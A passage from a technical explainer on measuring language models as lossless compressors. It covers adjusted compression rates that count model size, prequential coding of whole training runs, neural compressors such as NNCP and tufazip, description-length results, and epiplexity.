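The text results have a larger problem. The 200,000-parameter Transformer has a compression rate of 30.9% in the main table but 22.9% in the comparison of tokenizers. In that comparison, the 38-million-parameter model that reads single bytes has a rate of only 6.4%, which would put a small model trained on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia well ahead of Chinchilla 70B.

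The 38-million-parameter Transformer can be compared with the programs in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks them by the size of compressed enwik9 plus the decompressor. In March 2026 the best entry was Bellard's NNCP with 107.3 million bytes, or 10.7% of the original size, followed by cmix with 10.8%. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, which also limits memory and running time, lists a record of 110.8 million bytes. At two bytes per parameter, the Transformer takes up 76 megabytes, which brings the total to 14.0% when added to the 64 megabytes of compressed text. Storing each parameter in one byte, as contestants in Parameter Golf did, would reduce the total to about 10.2%, enough to rank first if the rounding did not make the predictions much worse.

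The overlap between enwik8 and enwik9 can't explain the result either. Even if the model had memorised enwik8 so well that the first tenth of the compressed file took up no space, it would still have compressed the other 900 megabytes to 7.1%. Bellard's *ts_zip*, a compressor built on a general language model with 169 million parameters, reduces enwik9 to 13.5%, not counting the size of the model. The 6.4% figure is therefore hard to accept as a measure of how well the Transformer predicted unseen articles, and the main table is a safer guide.

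### Counting the size of the model

A recipient needs the model to decompress the file, so a complete message has to include it. This is a two-part code, with the model first and then the data encoded with it. Greene explains that both parts have to be counted because otherwise someone could write a decompressor that already contains the whole dataset and claim to have compressed the dataset to nothing.

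Delétang and colleagues call the result the adjusted compression rate:

adjusted rate = (compressed size + model size) / raw size.

Delétang and colleagues stored each parameter in two bytes, a common format for running models. Chinchilla 70B therefore takes up 140 gigabytes, or 14,000% of the size of a one-gigabyte file, and the compressed text adds another 8.3%. Gzip's program is a few kilobytes, so including it makes no visible difference to gzip's compression ratio.

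The penalty also has a basis in theory. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, from 1964, is a weighted average of every predictor that a computer program can express. A predictor q whose program is k bits long gets a weight of 2^(−k). The average S therefore gives any text x at least 2^(−k) times the probability that q gives it. Taking logarithms,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + k.

The ideal predictor uses at most k more bits than q, however long the text is. The length of a two-part code has the same form, with the size of the model in place of k. The number of extra bits is fixed, so their share of the total shrinks as the text gets longer.

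A large enough text would make even Chinchilla 70B worthwhile. For N gigabytes of text similar to enwik9, LZMA2 would produce 0.230 N gigabytes and Chinchilla 140 + 0.083 N. The two are equal when

N = 140 / (0.230 − 0.083) ≈ 952 gigabytes.

This assumes that both rates stay the same on the additional text. The break-even point also depends on which compressor Chinchilla is compared with. A version of LZMA2 in Mahoney's ranking, tuned to look back over the whole file, compresses enwik9 to 19.7% of its original size, which would move the break-even point to about 1.2 terabytes. Against cmix it would be more than 5 terabytes, because Chinchilla's advantage is only about 2.5 percentage points. These stronger compressors are very slow. At its listed speed, cmix takes about a week to compress one gigabyte.

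Smaller models need less text to outperform a conventional compressor when their parameters are counted. The smallest Qwen3 model has 600 million parameters, which Greene stored in one byte each. Including them in the compressed size raised the model's result on the megabyte of news articles from 0.80 bits per byte to 4,801. Greene estimated that the model would overtake zstd, a modern general-purpose compressor, at about 2.88 gigabytes of similar text.

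### The best model size for a file

Larger models predict better but take more bytes to send, so each file has a model size that gives the lowest adjusted rate. Delétang and colleagues plotted adjusted rates for Transformers of many sizes on enwik7, enwik8 and enwik9, which are the first 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion bytes of the same Wikipedia extract. For each file, the rate falls as the model grows and then rises. Larger files reach their lowest rate with larger models.

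The three small Transformers in the main table show why. Suppose each one kept its raw rate on enwik9 whatever the length of the file. The adjusted rates would be roughly:

| Model | Size | 10 MB file | 100 MB file | 1 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200K | 0.4 MB | 34.9% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| 800K | 1.6 MB | 37.7% | 23.3% | 21.9% |
| 3.2M | 6.4 MB | 81.0% | 23.4% | 17.6% |

The smallest model is best for 10 megabytes and the largest for a gigabyte. At 100 megabytes, the 800,000-parameter and 3.2-million-parameter models are almost equal. By the same calculation, the 1-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla overtakes LZMA2 at about 17 gigabytes of text, the 7-billion version overtakes the 1-billion version at about 1.1 terabytes, and the 70-billion version becomes the best choice at about 6.6 terabytes.

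Delétang and colleagues concluded that the amount of data sets a hard limit on useful model size, and that scaling "is not a silver bullet". However, each curve rises at the right only because larger models take more bits to send, and the models' predictions can keep improving throughout. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and worse on new text. Someone who already has the model, or who wants to use it for something other than compressing one file, has no reason to stop at the model size where the curve is lowest.

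### Whether a training run has to pay for its parameters

The two-part code is the right measure for sending a finished model and one file to someone who has neither, but it is less suitable for judging a training run. The training program, the random starting values and the training data determine a model's parameters, so a recipient who gets the data piece by piece can repeat the training and never needs to be sent the parameters. Gu and colleagues describe this procedure, in which the message starts with the training code and then contains only compressed batches of text. Delétang and colleagues mention this alternative, called prequential coding, but did not use it.

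Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, accept that a recipient could retrain the network, but argue that it would then no longer count as pretrained. They are right about the task they studied, compressing new data with a model trained on something else. To recreate that model, the recipient would also need the original training data, which could be far larger than the parameters. The objection doesn't apply to measuring how well a model compressed its own training data, because the message delivers that data.

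Counting a fixed two bytes per parameter also measures learning badly. Before training, a short random seed is enough to reproduce all of a model's parameters, yet the adjusted rate already counts 140 gigabytes for a model the size of Chinchilla 70B, the same amount as at the end of training. Within one run, this adds a constant to every checkpoint's compressed size, which leaves the checkpoints' order unchanged but makes the improvement hard to see. If a 70-billion-parameter model's raw compression rate on a gigabyte of text fell from 12% to 8%, its adjusted rate would fall from 14,012% to 14,008%.

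The parameters also add much less to the compression rate when the dataset is as large as those developers use for training. For a 140-gigabyte model trained on 5 terabytes of text, transmitting every parameter would add only 2.8 percentage points to the compression rate of the training data.

### Learning within the context

A model with fixed parameters can still get better at predicting a file as it processes more of it. Delétang and colleagues took 100 sequences of 2,048 bytes from each dataset and measured the compression rate over longer and longer stretches. They compared gzip, Chinchilla 1B and a Transformer trained on enwik8. Most of the rates fell quickly as the sequences got longer. Chinchilla had the lowest rate at every length on all three kinds of data.

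Gzip improves because it has more earlier text to point back to. A language model can do more with the same text, such as inferring the language, topic or format and adjusting its predictions. Researchers call this in-context learning. It happens while the model processes the text and does not change its parameters.

A simplified example shows how this shortens a file. Suppose a model starts out almost certain that it is reading English, but gives a probability of 1/1,024 to the hypothesis that it is reading slowly changing symbols. If the symbols do change slowly, suppose encoding them takes 10 bits per symbol under the English hypothesis and 3 under the other. The model weights each hypothesis by how well it has predicted so far, so it soon relies almost entirely on the better one. By the inequality above, it needs at most 10 + 3n bits for n symbols, where the extra 10 bits come from the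 starting probability of 1/1,024. That averages at most 4 bits per symbol over 10 symbols and 3.1 over 100. A real network doesn't necessarily keep an explicit list of hypotheses, but its compression rate falls in a similar way.

A checkpoint's compression ratio reflects both what training has stored in the parameters and what the model learns from the test text as it processes it. A later checkpoint may have a better ratio because its parameters store more information about the world or because it adapts faster to the text. Measuring the compression rate separately for early and late positions in the context can help distinguish these causes.

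Further training can capture some things that adaptation through the context misses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sorted chat conversations into ten groups by topic and trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each. On the general chat group, the compression rate was 49% with gzip, 20% with the unmodified language model and 13% with the matching adapter. Adapters for the wrong topics averaged 17%, so some of the gain came from adjusting to chat text in general and the rest from adjusting to the topic. To decompress the text, the recipient would need the adapter as well as the model.

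### Why a text model can compress photographs

Delétang and colleagues attribute the image and speech results to in-context learning. After conversion to characters, a patch of clear sky becomes a long run of the same few letters. Web pages, code and tables contain many kinds of repetition, and a model trained on them can predict that a recent letter will recur even if it hasn't learned that the letter stands for a shade of grey. The model does lose some information because the conversion puts the pixels in a single line, so the pixel directly above another one appears a whole row earlier in the text.

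Another possible explanation is that Chinchilla had already seen images or audio encoded as text on some website, though Delétang and colleagues considered this unlikely. The results can't be explained by a coding scheme that shortens files without patterns, because random bytes compressed with Chinchilla 70B took up 100.8% of their raw size.

The small Transformers may have failed on images because they had far fewer parameters than Chinchilla, or because they were trained only on Wikipedia. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, provide some evidence about these explanations. They trained small Transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes, 1,650 times the size of enwik8. The training data was text, images, audio, or an equal mixture of two or all three. They then compressed a gigabyte of each kind of data from sources not used in training, and included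 the parameters in the compressed size.

Their models did well on any kind of data they had trained on. The largest took up 40.3 megabytes, so counting the parameters added at most about 4 percentage points to the compression rate. On audio, the best adjusted rate was 49%, compared with 51% for NNCP and 54% for FLAC. Training on a mixture made the models only slightly worse at each kind of data. But models that had not trained on images or audio compressed them no better than the ordinary compressors did, even after training on 165 gigabytes of text.

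More text was therefore not enough for a small model. Size probably matters, which is consistent with Chinchilla compressing images better at 70B parameters than at 1B. But comparing Chinchilla with the small models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because they were trained on different text and Chinchilla used a tokenizer, while the small models took bytes directly as input. Still, training a language model to predict text seems to produce a good compression rate on unfamiliar data only under some conditions.

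### Newer models and other texts

LLMZip, a compressor built on LLaMA-7B, provided separate evidence in 2023 that a pretrained language model can compress English text well. Its compressed sizes, like those in most later studies, do not include the size of the model.

Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% compression rate there may come partly from text it had already seen. Greene tested Qwen3 on news articles published a year after its release, and the 14-billion-parameter version compressed them to 7.5% of their raw size. It compressed a papal encyclical published in May 2026 to 0.56 bits per byte, or 7.0%. These results show that a language model can reach rates this low on text it hasn't seen, but they don't show that Qwen3 is a better compressor than Chinchilla, because the texts are different. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which is full of invented words, the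 same Qwen3 model needed 1.87 bits per byte, compared with 3.25 for zstd.

The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of file. According to its documentation, *ts_zip*, which uses a 169-million-parameter model, hardly compresses binary files. This is consistent with the poor transfer that Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found in small models.

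## Treating a whole training run as compression

Prequential coding avoids sending a model's parameters, because the recipient repeats the training. The sender encodes each batch of training text with the model in its current state, then trains the model on that batch. The recipient decodes the batch and trains an identical model on it in the same way, so it can decode the next one. By the end, the recipient has the training text and the trained model. The statistician Philip Dawid coined the name from "predictive" and "sequential" in 1984. The method gives a single compression ratio for a whole training run, including the early steps, when the model still predicts badly.

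### Encoding and training in turn

The sender and the recipient must start with the same training program. It fixes the model's architecture, the tokenizer, the batch size, the rule for updating the parameters, and a random seed, which is a short number from which both computers generate the same starting parameters. The sender then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current model on the next batch to get a probability for each token.
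2. Encode the batch with arithmetic coding, using those probabilities, and send it.
3. Update the parameters by gradient descent on the same batch.

The recipient starts with the same untrained model as the sender and decodes the first batch token by token, adding each token to the context for the next. The parameters stay fixed until the batch is complete. The recipient then has the exact text the sender used for the first update, and can calculate the same gradient and make the same update. The two models match again, so the recipient can decode the second batch.

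Ordinary training already includes the first and third steps. Developers who only want to know how long the message would be can skip the second step and add up the losses in the training log.

### The length of the message

Gu and colleagues restate this as a theorem and credit the proof to the AI researcher Jack Rae. Suppose a program trains a model once through a text, in T batches of B tokens each. If L₁, L₂, …, L_T are the average losses of the batches in bits per token, the length of the compressed text is

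B · (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T) + length of the training program.

The proof has to show that the message has this length and that the recipient can decode it. Arithmetic coding gives each token a code length equal to its surprisal. L_t is the average surprisal per token in batch t, so the total code length for the batch's B tokens is B · L_t.

The recipient can recover the whole text by decoding the batches in order. The sender's and recipient's models start out identical because they come from the same program and seed. If they are identical before a given batch, the recipient decodes it correctly and makes the same update as the sender, so the models are also identical before the next batch.

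On a chart of loss against the number of tokens processed, each batch is a strip B tokens wide and L_t bits high. The total area of the strips is the length of the compressed text, so researchers call this length the area under the loss curve. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) explains that the total must also include a description of the learning algorithm, because a recipient couldn't decode anything without the algorithm.

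For a large training run, the size of the program hardly affects the length of the message. A run on 10 billion tokens, averaging 4.5 bytes each, covers 45 gigabytes of text. If the loss averages 2.4 nats per token over the run, the text compresses to 4.3 gigabytes, and a megabyte of training code would add about 0.02% to the message.

The formula for prequential coding does not include the number of parameters, so a larger model shortens the message whenever it lowers the sum of the losses. The adjusted compression rate, by contrast, counts the parameters as part of the compressed size. Gu and colleagues argue that prequential coding therefore fits better with the finding that language models usually improve as they get larger.

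### An example with five batches

Suppose a model trains on five batches of 1,000 tokens each, and each token takes 16 bits uncompressed. Its losses on these batches are 16, 8, 5, 4 and 3 bits per token.

| Batch | Loss (bits per token) | Compressed size so far | Ratio for this batch | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16,000 bits | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 24,000 bits | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 29,000 bits | 3.2 | 1.7 |
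| 4 | 4 | 33,000 bits | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 36,000 bits | 5.3 | 2.2 |

The whole run compresses 80,000 bits to 36,000, not counting the training program, which gives a ratio of 2.2. The last loss alone gives 16 ÷ 3, or 5.3. That ratio measures how well the model predicts new text after four updates, and it applies to someone who already has the model at that stage. The whole-run ratio is lower because it also counts the bits needed to encode the earlier batches, when the model predicted less well. The first batch, which the untrained model could not compress at all, makes up 44% of the message.

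A second model might have losses of 16, 12, 9, 6 and 3 on the same batches. It ends at the same loss but needs 46,000 bits, for a ratio of only 1.7. The whole-run ratio is therefore higher for a model that learns quickly than for one that reaches the same loss more slowly.

The compression ratio for a whole run is less useful for finding out when the model learned. Suppose the first run continued for another five batches and the loss stayed at 3 bits. The compressed size would reach 51,000 bits for 160,000 bits of text. The ratio would rise from 2.2 to 3.1 even though the model had stopped improving, because the early losses would make up a smaller share of the total. Finding out when a model improved requires looking at the individual losses.

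The ratio also depends on the batch size. If the program had put all 5,000 tokens into one batch, the untrained model would have encoded all of them, and the ratio would have been 1. A fair comparison of two runs therefore needs the same text and batch size, unless the researcher wants to study the effect of batch size.

### When the training log gives the right answer

The program must calculate each batch's loss before the model trains on that batch. Ordinary training software already does this, because it uses the loss to calculate the update. A loss measured after the update would be too low, and it would correspond to a message that nobody could decode, because the recipient would need the batch to build the model that decodes it.

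The losses must consist only of surprisals, so if the training program adds a penalty for large parameters, that penalty has to be subtracted before the losses are added up. Any text that the program leaves out or cuts off isn't part of the message, so it can't count towards the original size. Shuffling the documents is harmless, because a recipient with the same seed can put them back in order.

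The recipient also needs anything else that shaped the run. A learning rate takes a few bytes to send, a vocabulary learned from other text takes more, and parameters from an earlier training run can take far more. If engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings partway through, the message also has to include instructions for repeating those steps.

The computers that compress and decompress the data must do exactly the same arithmetic. This is even harder than with a fixed model, because a small rounding difference in one update changes the parameters and so affects every later prediction. *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (Bellard, 2019) describes a custom software library for the compressor NNCP that gives identical results on different processors and operating systems. A later version of NNCP used the standard library PyTorch in its deterministic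 mode. According to *NNCP v2* (Bellard, 2021), this guarantees identical models only if both computers have exactly the same hardware and software.

A developer who only wants the code length doesn't have to meet this last condition, because the sum of the losses is the length of the message that a recipient with identical arithmetic could decode.

### Why later passes don't count

Developers often train a model on the same text several times. Each pass is called an epoch, and only the first counts toward the prequential code length, because the recipient has all the text by the end of it. Suppose the model in the example went through its five batches again, with a loss of 2 bits per token. Encoding them a second time would add 10,000 bits to the message without delivering anything new. The recipient can build the improved model only after receiving the text, so the sender couldn't replace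 the original losses with the lower ones, and the code length would remain 36,000 bits.

If a document occurs twice in the training text, the message has to reproduce both copies, so both count towards the original size and the compressed size. The second copy may take very few bits if training on the first has made the text easy to predict.

Retraining on old text can still shorten the rest of the message, provided that the recipient does the same. After every 500,000 symbols, NNCP v2 retrains its model on the previous 10 million, which the recipient has already decoded. Each symbol gets the equivalent of about 20 epochs of training but enters the message only once. Bellard reported that the largest version of NNCP v2 compressed enwik9 to 112.2 million bytes, compared with 119.2 million for the previous NNCP. Other changes to the model contributed to this improvement, so the figures don't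 show how much came from retraining.

### Why the code is shorter than the parameters

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares prequential coding with sending a network's parameters, using image classifiers. The sender and recipient both have the images, and the sender has to transmit the correct label for each one. With ten possible labels and no model, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

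The experiments used 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, two standard image collections. The table shows how many bits each method needed.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Parameters at 32 bits each | over 8.6 million | over 428 million |
| Parameters after compression | over 400,000 | over 14 million |
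| Prequential code | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The two rows for parameters leave out the bits needed to encode the labels, so the complete messages would be longer. Even the compressed parameters took far more bits than encoding the labels without any model. Prequential coding reduced the labels to 2% of their original size on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. The networks that achieved this classified 99.5% and 93.3% of new images correctly.

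The prequential code doesn't need to include the network's parameters, because the recipient can recalculate them. It needs many bits only for labels that the network failed to predict with confidence. If a network learns to recognise digits from the first few thousand examples, most of the remaining labels take almost no bits to encode. Blier and Ollivier concluded that a network with many parameters can still compress data well, as long as it generalises well from the data it has seen so far.

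Classical theory gave no reason to expect such a large difference. For simple statistical models, and under strong assumptions, sending the parameters efficiently and prequential coding should both take about

n · H + (d/2) · log₂ n

bits. Here n is the number of labels, H is the entropy of a label given its image, and d is the number of parameters. For a network with 13 million parameters and 50,000 labels, the second term would be about 100 million bits, over 2,000 times the code length that Blier and Ollivier measured on CIFAR-10. The formula assumes that the data determine a separate best value for each parameter, which is generally not true of neural networks.

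Blier and Ollivier also proved that no code can use much less than 3.32 bits per label if the labels are random. The probability that any given code saves more than 11 bits over the entire dataset is less than 1 in 1,000. A large enough network can still memorize random training labels perfectly, but this doesn't shorten a prequential code, because the network has to predict each label before training on it.

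They divided the labels into blocks and, before encoding each block, trained a network on all the labels already sent. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a similar approximation because an exact calculation would require training a new network for every example. An ordinary language model run instead usually makes one update per batch and continues from there. This requires no extra computation, but the model may learn less from one update on a batch than from thorough retraining, so the resulting code may be longer than necessary.

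Early mistakes can also hide later progress. On CIFAR-10, one of the networks needed about 1,000 examples before it could encode new labels in fewer than 3.32 bits each, the length without a model. It needed about 5,000 before its total code length fell below the total without a model. A poor whole-run ratio after a short run may therefore mean only that a large model hasn't yet saved enough bits to offset the extra ones it used early on. Blier and Ollivier shortened the code by switching between models during the run, including copies of the same network that had trained for different lengths of time.

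Blier and Ollivier subtract the final model's total loss on the data from the prequential code length, and interpret the difference as the information the model's parameters contain about the data.

### Compressors that learn as they go

The first version of NNCP, from 2019, applied prequential coding to text. It started with an untrained network and went through the file once. Bellard pointed out that the compressed size therefore shows how quickly a network learns, and that published results on language models usually don't make this clear.

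Bellard tested a Transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one symbol at a time and carries a summary forward. Transformers had the better results on standard language modelling tests, but the LSTM produced the smaller files:

| Network | enwik8 (100 million bytes) | enwik9 (1 billion bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 16.9 million bytes | 128.3 million bytes |
| Transformer | 18.1 million bytes | 130.4 million bytes |

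The Transformer learned more slowly, but by the later part of enwik9 it was compressing new text at least as well as the LSTM. Its disadvantage over the whole file shrank from 7% on enwik8 to less than 2% on enwik9, because the slow start made up a smaller share of the longer file. The LSTM still produced the smaller compressed file, although someone choosing a network by its final loss might have preferred the Transformer.

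Bellard found that smaller batches compressed slightly better but used the processor less efficiently, and settled on a batch size of 16 for the LSTM. Decompression took 1.5 times as long as compression for the LSTM and 3 times as long for the Transformer. The sender has the whole text and can process a stretch of it at once, but the recipient has to decode each symbol before predicting the next.

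Bellard's *NNCP* reports that the October 2023 version of the program reduced enwik8 to 14.9% of its original size and enwik9 to 10.7%. The network has already trained on a lot of text by the time it compresses most of enwik9, the longer file. Learning doesn't explain all of the improvement, because gzip also does better on enwik9, reducing it to 32.3% compared with 36.4% for enwik8. Gzip can't use anything more than 32 kilobytes back, so the later text must be somewhat easier to compress. But the ratio of compressed to original size was 29% lower on enwik9 for NNCP and only 11% lower for gzip, which suggests that learning accounts for much of the difference. In Mahoney's benchmark, NNCP took just under three days to compress enwik9 and about as long to decompress it.

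*tufazip* (Tommy He, October 2026) describes a compressor that reduced enwik9, a billion bytes of text, to 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder. It uses a Transformer with 163 million parameters, which continues to learn as it works through the file. The compressed file doesn't include the trained parameters, because the recipient recreates them by repeating the training. At one byte each, they would take up more space than the entire compressed file. Even at half a byte each, they would leave only about 24 million of the 105 million bytes for encoding the text.

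The compressor tufazip starts with parameters from a smaller trained model, whereas the first NNCP starts with random ones. The smaller model has 34 million parameters and is compressed to 4.33 million bytes, or about one bit per parameter. The compressor copies two of its layers into the twelve layers of the larger model, which then learn separately. The 4.33 million bytes count towards the final size, so including the smaller model reduces the total only if the better start saves more than that on the text. This combines a small two-part code with prequential coding.

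The model in *ts_zip* is similar in size to tufazip's but doesn't learn from the file. It compresses enwik9 to 135.4 million bytes, not counting the model itself. The file tufazip produces is 22% smaller and includes everything the recipient needs. The two programs use different kinds of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

Tufazip ranked second in Mahoney's benchmark when He submitted it on September 7. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that a dozen hybrid compressors can beat its score, but they all combine a neural network with other statistical methods rather than relying on a network alone. Downing also reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 data-centre chips and about a week to compress or decompress the file.

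### Choosing examples to improve the ratio

The whole-run ratio rises when a model learns faster, so researchers can use it as a goal for training. Gu and colleagues tried to raise it by varying the weight of each training example at each step, whereas ordinary training weights all examples equally. They looked for the weights that would minimise the area under the curve of a target loss, measured on a separate set of texts.

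The Learning Law is a theoretical result about the best possible schedule of weights. Under that schedule, all examples with non-zero weight contribute equally to learning at any moment. An example's contribution is the dot product of the gradient of its own loss and the gradient of the target loss. It is positive if training on the example lowers the target loss, and negative if it raises it.

Suppose two examples have contributions of 3 and 1. With equal weights, the target loss falls at a rate of ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2. Giving the first example three quarters of the weight raises the rate to 2.5. As the model learns from that example, its contribution normally shrinks, and the advantage of favouring it disappears. In the ideal schedule, every example that has any weight has the same contribution, equal to the rate at which the target loss is falling. While the model is still improving, examples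 with zero or negative contributions get no weight.

Satisfying the law is necessary but not sufficient for a schedule to be the best. Putting all the weight on one example would usually be a poor way to train, yet it satisfies the law automatically because there is no other example to compare it with. The derivation also assumes very small training steps that each use the full dataset, while ordinary training takes larger steps on small batches.

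To test the law, Gu and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer with 1.7 million parameters on 16,384 short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They corrupted half of the training sentences by replacing, repeating or deleting tokens. They used 512 uncorrupted passages as the target texts and another 512 as a test set. They first trained the model for 4,000 steps with equal weights on all training examples, then repeatedly adjusted those weights to reduce the area under the target loss curve.

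With the improved schedule, the model reached the ordinary run's final test loss in about 1,660 steps, 2.41 times faster. The examples' contributions became more equal as the compression ratio rose, as the law predicts. The speed-up grew from 2.16 times in a 1,000-step run to 2.48 times in an 8,000-step run. Gu and colleagues extended the fitted curves to estimate a speed-up of more than 9 times for a run of 10 million steps. That is over a thousand times longer than any run they tested, so the estimate is very uncertain. The artificial errors probably made a better schedule easier to find, since a schedule could improve simply by avoiding corrupted sentences.

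The speed-up doesn't account for the computation needed to find the schedule. The schedule has a separate weight for each of 16,384 examples at each of 4,000 steps, or about 65 million weights, nearly 40 times the number of parameters in the model. To adjust them, the program has to calculate how each weight affects the losses at all later steps. Gu and colleagues compare this to training a network with 8,000 layers, which is the number of layers in the model multiplied by the number of training steps. The experiment therefore estimates how much faster a model could learn with a nearly ideal schedule, but it doesn't provide a practical way to save computing time. Gu and colleagues left methods that need less computation to future work.

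*In-context learning and Occam's razor* also aims to minimise the prequential code length, but by changing the learning algorithm rather than the weights of the examples. It looks for an algorithm that can predict new data well after seeing only a little.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their use of the compression theorem is "not entirely rigorous". The theorem applies to the sum of the losses on each new batch during a single pass through the training text. In their experiments, the model sees the training data many times, and the losses in the sum come from other texts. They argue that the sum can still represent the number of bits needed to compress text from the target distribution as the model learns.

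The summed loss would be the length of a real code if the sender and recipient already shared the training data and schedule, and if the sender encoded new target text at every step. But the experiment measures the loss on the same 512 passages 4,000 times. The recipient would also need the model's 65 million weights to decode passages that contain at most 32,768 tokens, or about 400,000 bits before compression. The sum measures how quickly the model learns to predict the target texts, but the ratio calculated from it isn't the compression ratio of any message the sender could transmit.

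## Separating learned structure from unpredictable detail

A low compression ratio can mean that the model is weak or that the data is random. No model can compress random bytes, and a badly trained model may do no better on text full of patterns. The loss curve of a training run helps to tell these cases apart. Some of the bits used to encode the data during the run describe detail that even the final model can't predict. The rest are extra bits used earlier in the run, before the model had learned the patterns that would have made them unnecessary.

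### Splitting the code length

The first run in the five-batch example took 36,000 bits to encode 5,000 tokens and ended with a loss of 3 bits per token. At that final loss, all five batches would have taken 15,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier interpreted the excess 21,000 bits as the information stored in the parameters. On a chart of the loss, the excess is the area between the curve and the final loss, and the 15,000 bits are the rectangle below it.

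Researchers can make the same split at any point in a run, using the loss reached so far:

| After batch | Code length so far | Length at the current loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 29,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 33,000 | 16,000 | 17,000 |
| 5 | 36,000 | 15,000 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 51,000 | 30,000 | 21,000 |

In the last row, the run has continued for five more batches with the loss stuck at 3 bits. The whole-run compression ratio keeps rising, but the excess stays at 21,000 bits because the model has stopped improving.

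When the loss falls, the excess grows by the size of the drop multiplied by the number of tokens already encoded. The drop from 4 bits to 3 came after 4,000 tokens, so it added 4,000 bits. A small drop late in a long run can therefore add more than a large drop near the start.

A model can have a large excess just because it learns slowly. The slower model in the same example needed 46,000 bits and also ended at 3 bits per token, so its excess was 31,000 bits, yet it predicts new text no better than the first model. A measure of how much structure the data contains therefore has to be defined relative to the best available learner.

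### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define such a measure for an observer who can run a program for at most T steps. Among all programs that can assign a probability to the dataset X within that time, they take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the expected length of the data when encoded with it. This is a two-part code with a time limit. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X) (from "epistemic complexity"), which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The expected length of the data when encoded with that program is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what remains unpredictable to the observer.

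For a string of n random bits, the best program is a few lines long and gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is tiny and the time-bounded entropy is about n bits. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if describing its patterns requires a long program, and those patterns save more bits than the program takes up. A collection of animal photographs has such patterns, but shuffling the pixels in each photograph destroys nearly all of them.

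The time limit matters because some data only looks random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can distinguish from random ones. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, and the Shannon entropy of the output is only k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer restricted to reasonably fast programs, the time-bounded entropy is close to n bits and the epiplexity is close to constant. (The restriction is to polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.)

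Sophistication, an older measure from 1988, also separates structure from noise but has no time limit. Adding a time limit makes it useless, because a short program that runs any other program and stops it after a fixed time could then count as the "structure" of every string. All the real information would be in the program it runs. Epiplexity avoids this by applying the time limit to a program that must assign probabilities to all possible strings.

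Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of data can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This lower bound is far below their estimates for natural text, so the evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. Sending a network's parameters one by one would greatly overstate the information in them. They use the excess from prequential coding instead:

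S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)].

Zᵢ is a piece of training data, Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final model. If the run goes through its data only once, researchers can replace the second term with the final model's loss on held-out text.

Someone who already had the final model could receive the data in fewer bits than the prequential message takes, and the difference should be the number of bits needed to describe the model alone. For the shortest possible descriptions, a theorem called the symmetry of information justifies this subtraction.

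The estimate is not rigorous, for two reasons. First, a loss curve gives only upper bounds on the shortest descriptions, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too low or too high. In the five-batch example, suppose the shortest description took 34,000 bits for the data and model together, and 10,000 bits for the data given the model. The model would then account for 24,000 bits, more than the estimate of 21,000. Second, the theorem shows that a short program for the model exists, but not that it runs within the time limit.

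Finzi and colleagues get from the excess of one run to the epiplexity of a dataset by training models of many sizes and recording the results at many points during training. For each compute budget, they choose the model with the shortest two-part code, which is its excess plus the code length of the data at its final loss. The budget covers both training the model and using it to compress the data. Of the two five-batch runs, they would choose the first because its total is shorter. A single loss curve therefore measures how much one model learned, and another model might have given a shorter code for the same data.

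### Requential coding

Requential coding gives an actual code for a model, with a known running time. The sender trains a teacher model on real data and saves checkpoints. The sender and the recipient then start with identical untrained student models. At each step, the sender transmits text sampled from the teacher, and both train their students on it. At the end, the recipient has the trained student but has never received the real data.

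This saves bits because the student needs only some text sampled with the teacher's probabilities, not a particular text. The sender and recipient can use a shared random seed to generate the same list of candidate texts from the student. The sender picks a candidate so that the choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends that candidate's position in the list. If the student already agrees with the teacher, the first candidate is good enough.

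The expected cost of a step is KL + log₂(1 + KL) + 4 bits, where KL is the KL divergence from the teacher to the student. Each step covers a large batch of text, so the last two terms are usually negligible. Suppose the teacher is predicting a fair coin. The divergence is zero if the student also gives heads and tails probabilities of 1/2, and about 0.21 bits per toss if it gives them 1/4 and 3/4. Prequential coding would need a full bit per toss even with a perfect model, because it has to reproduce the actual tosses.

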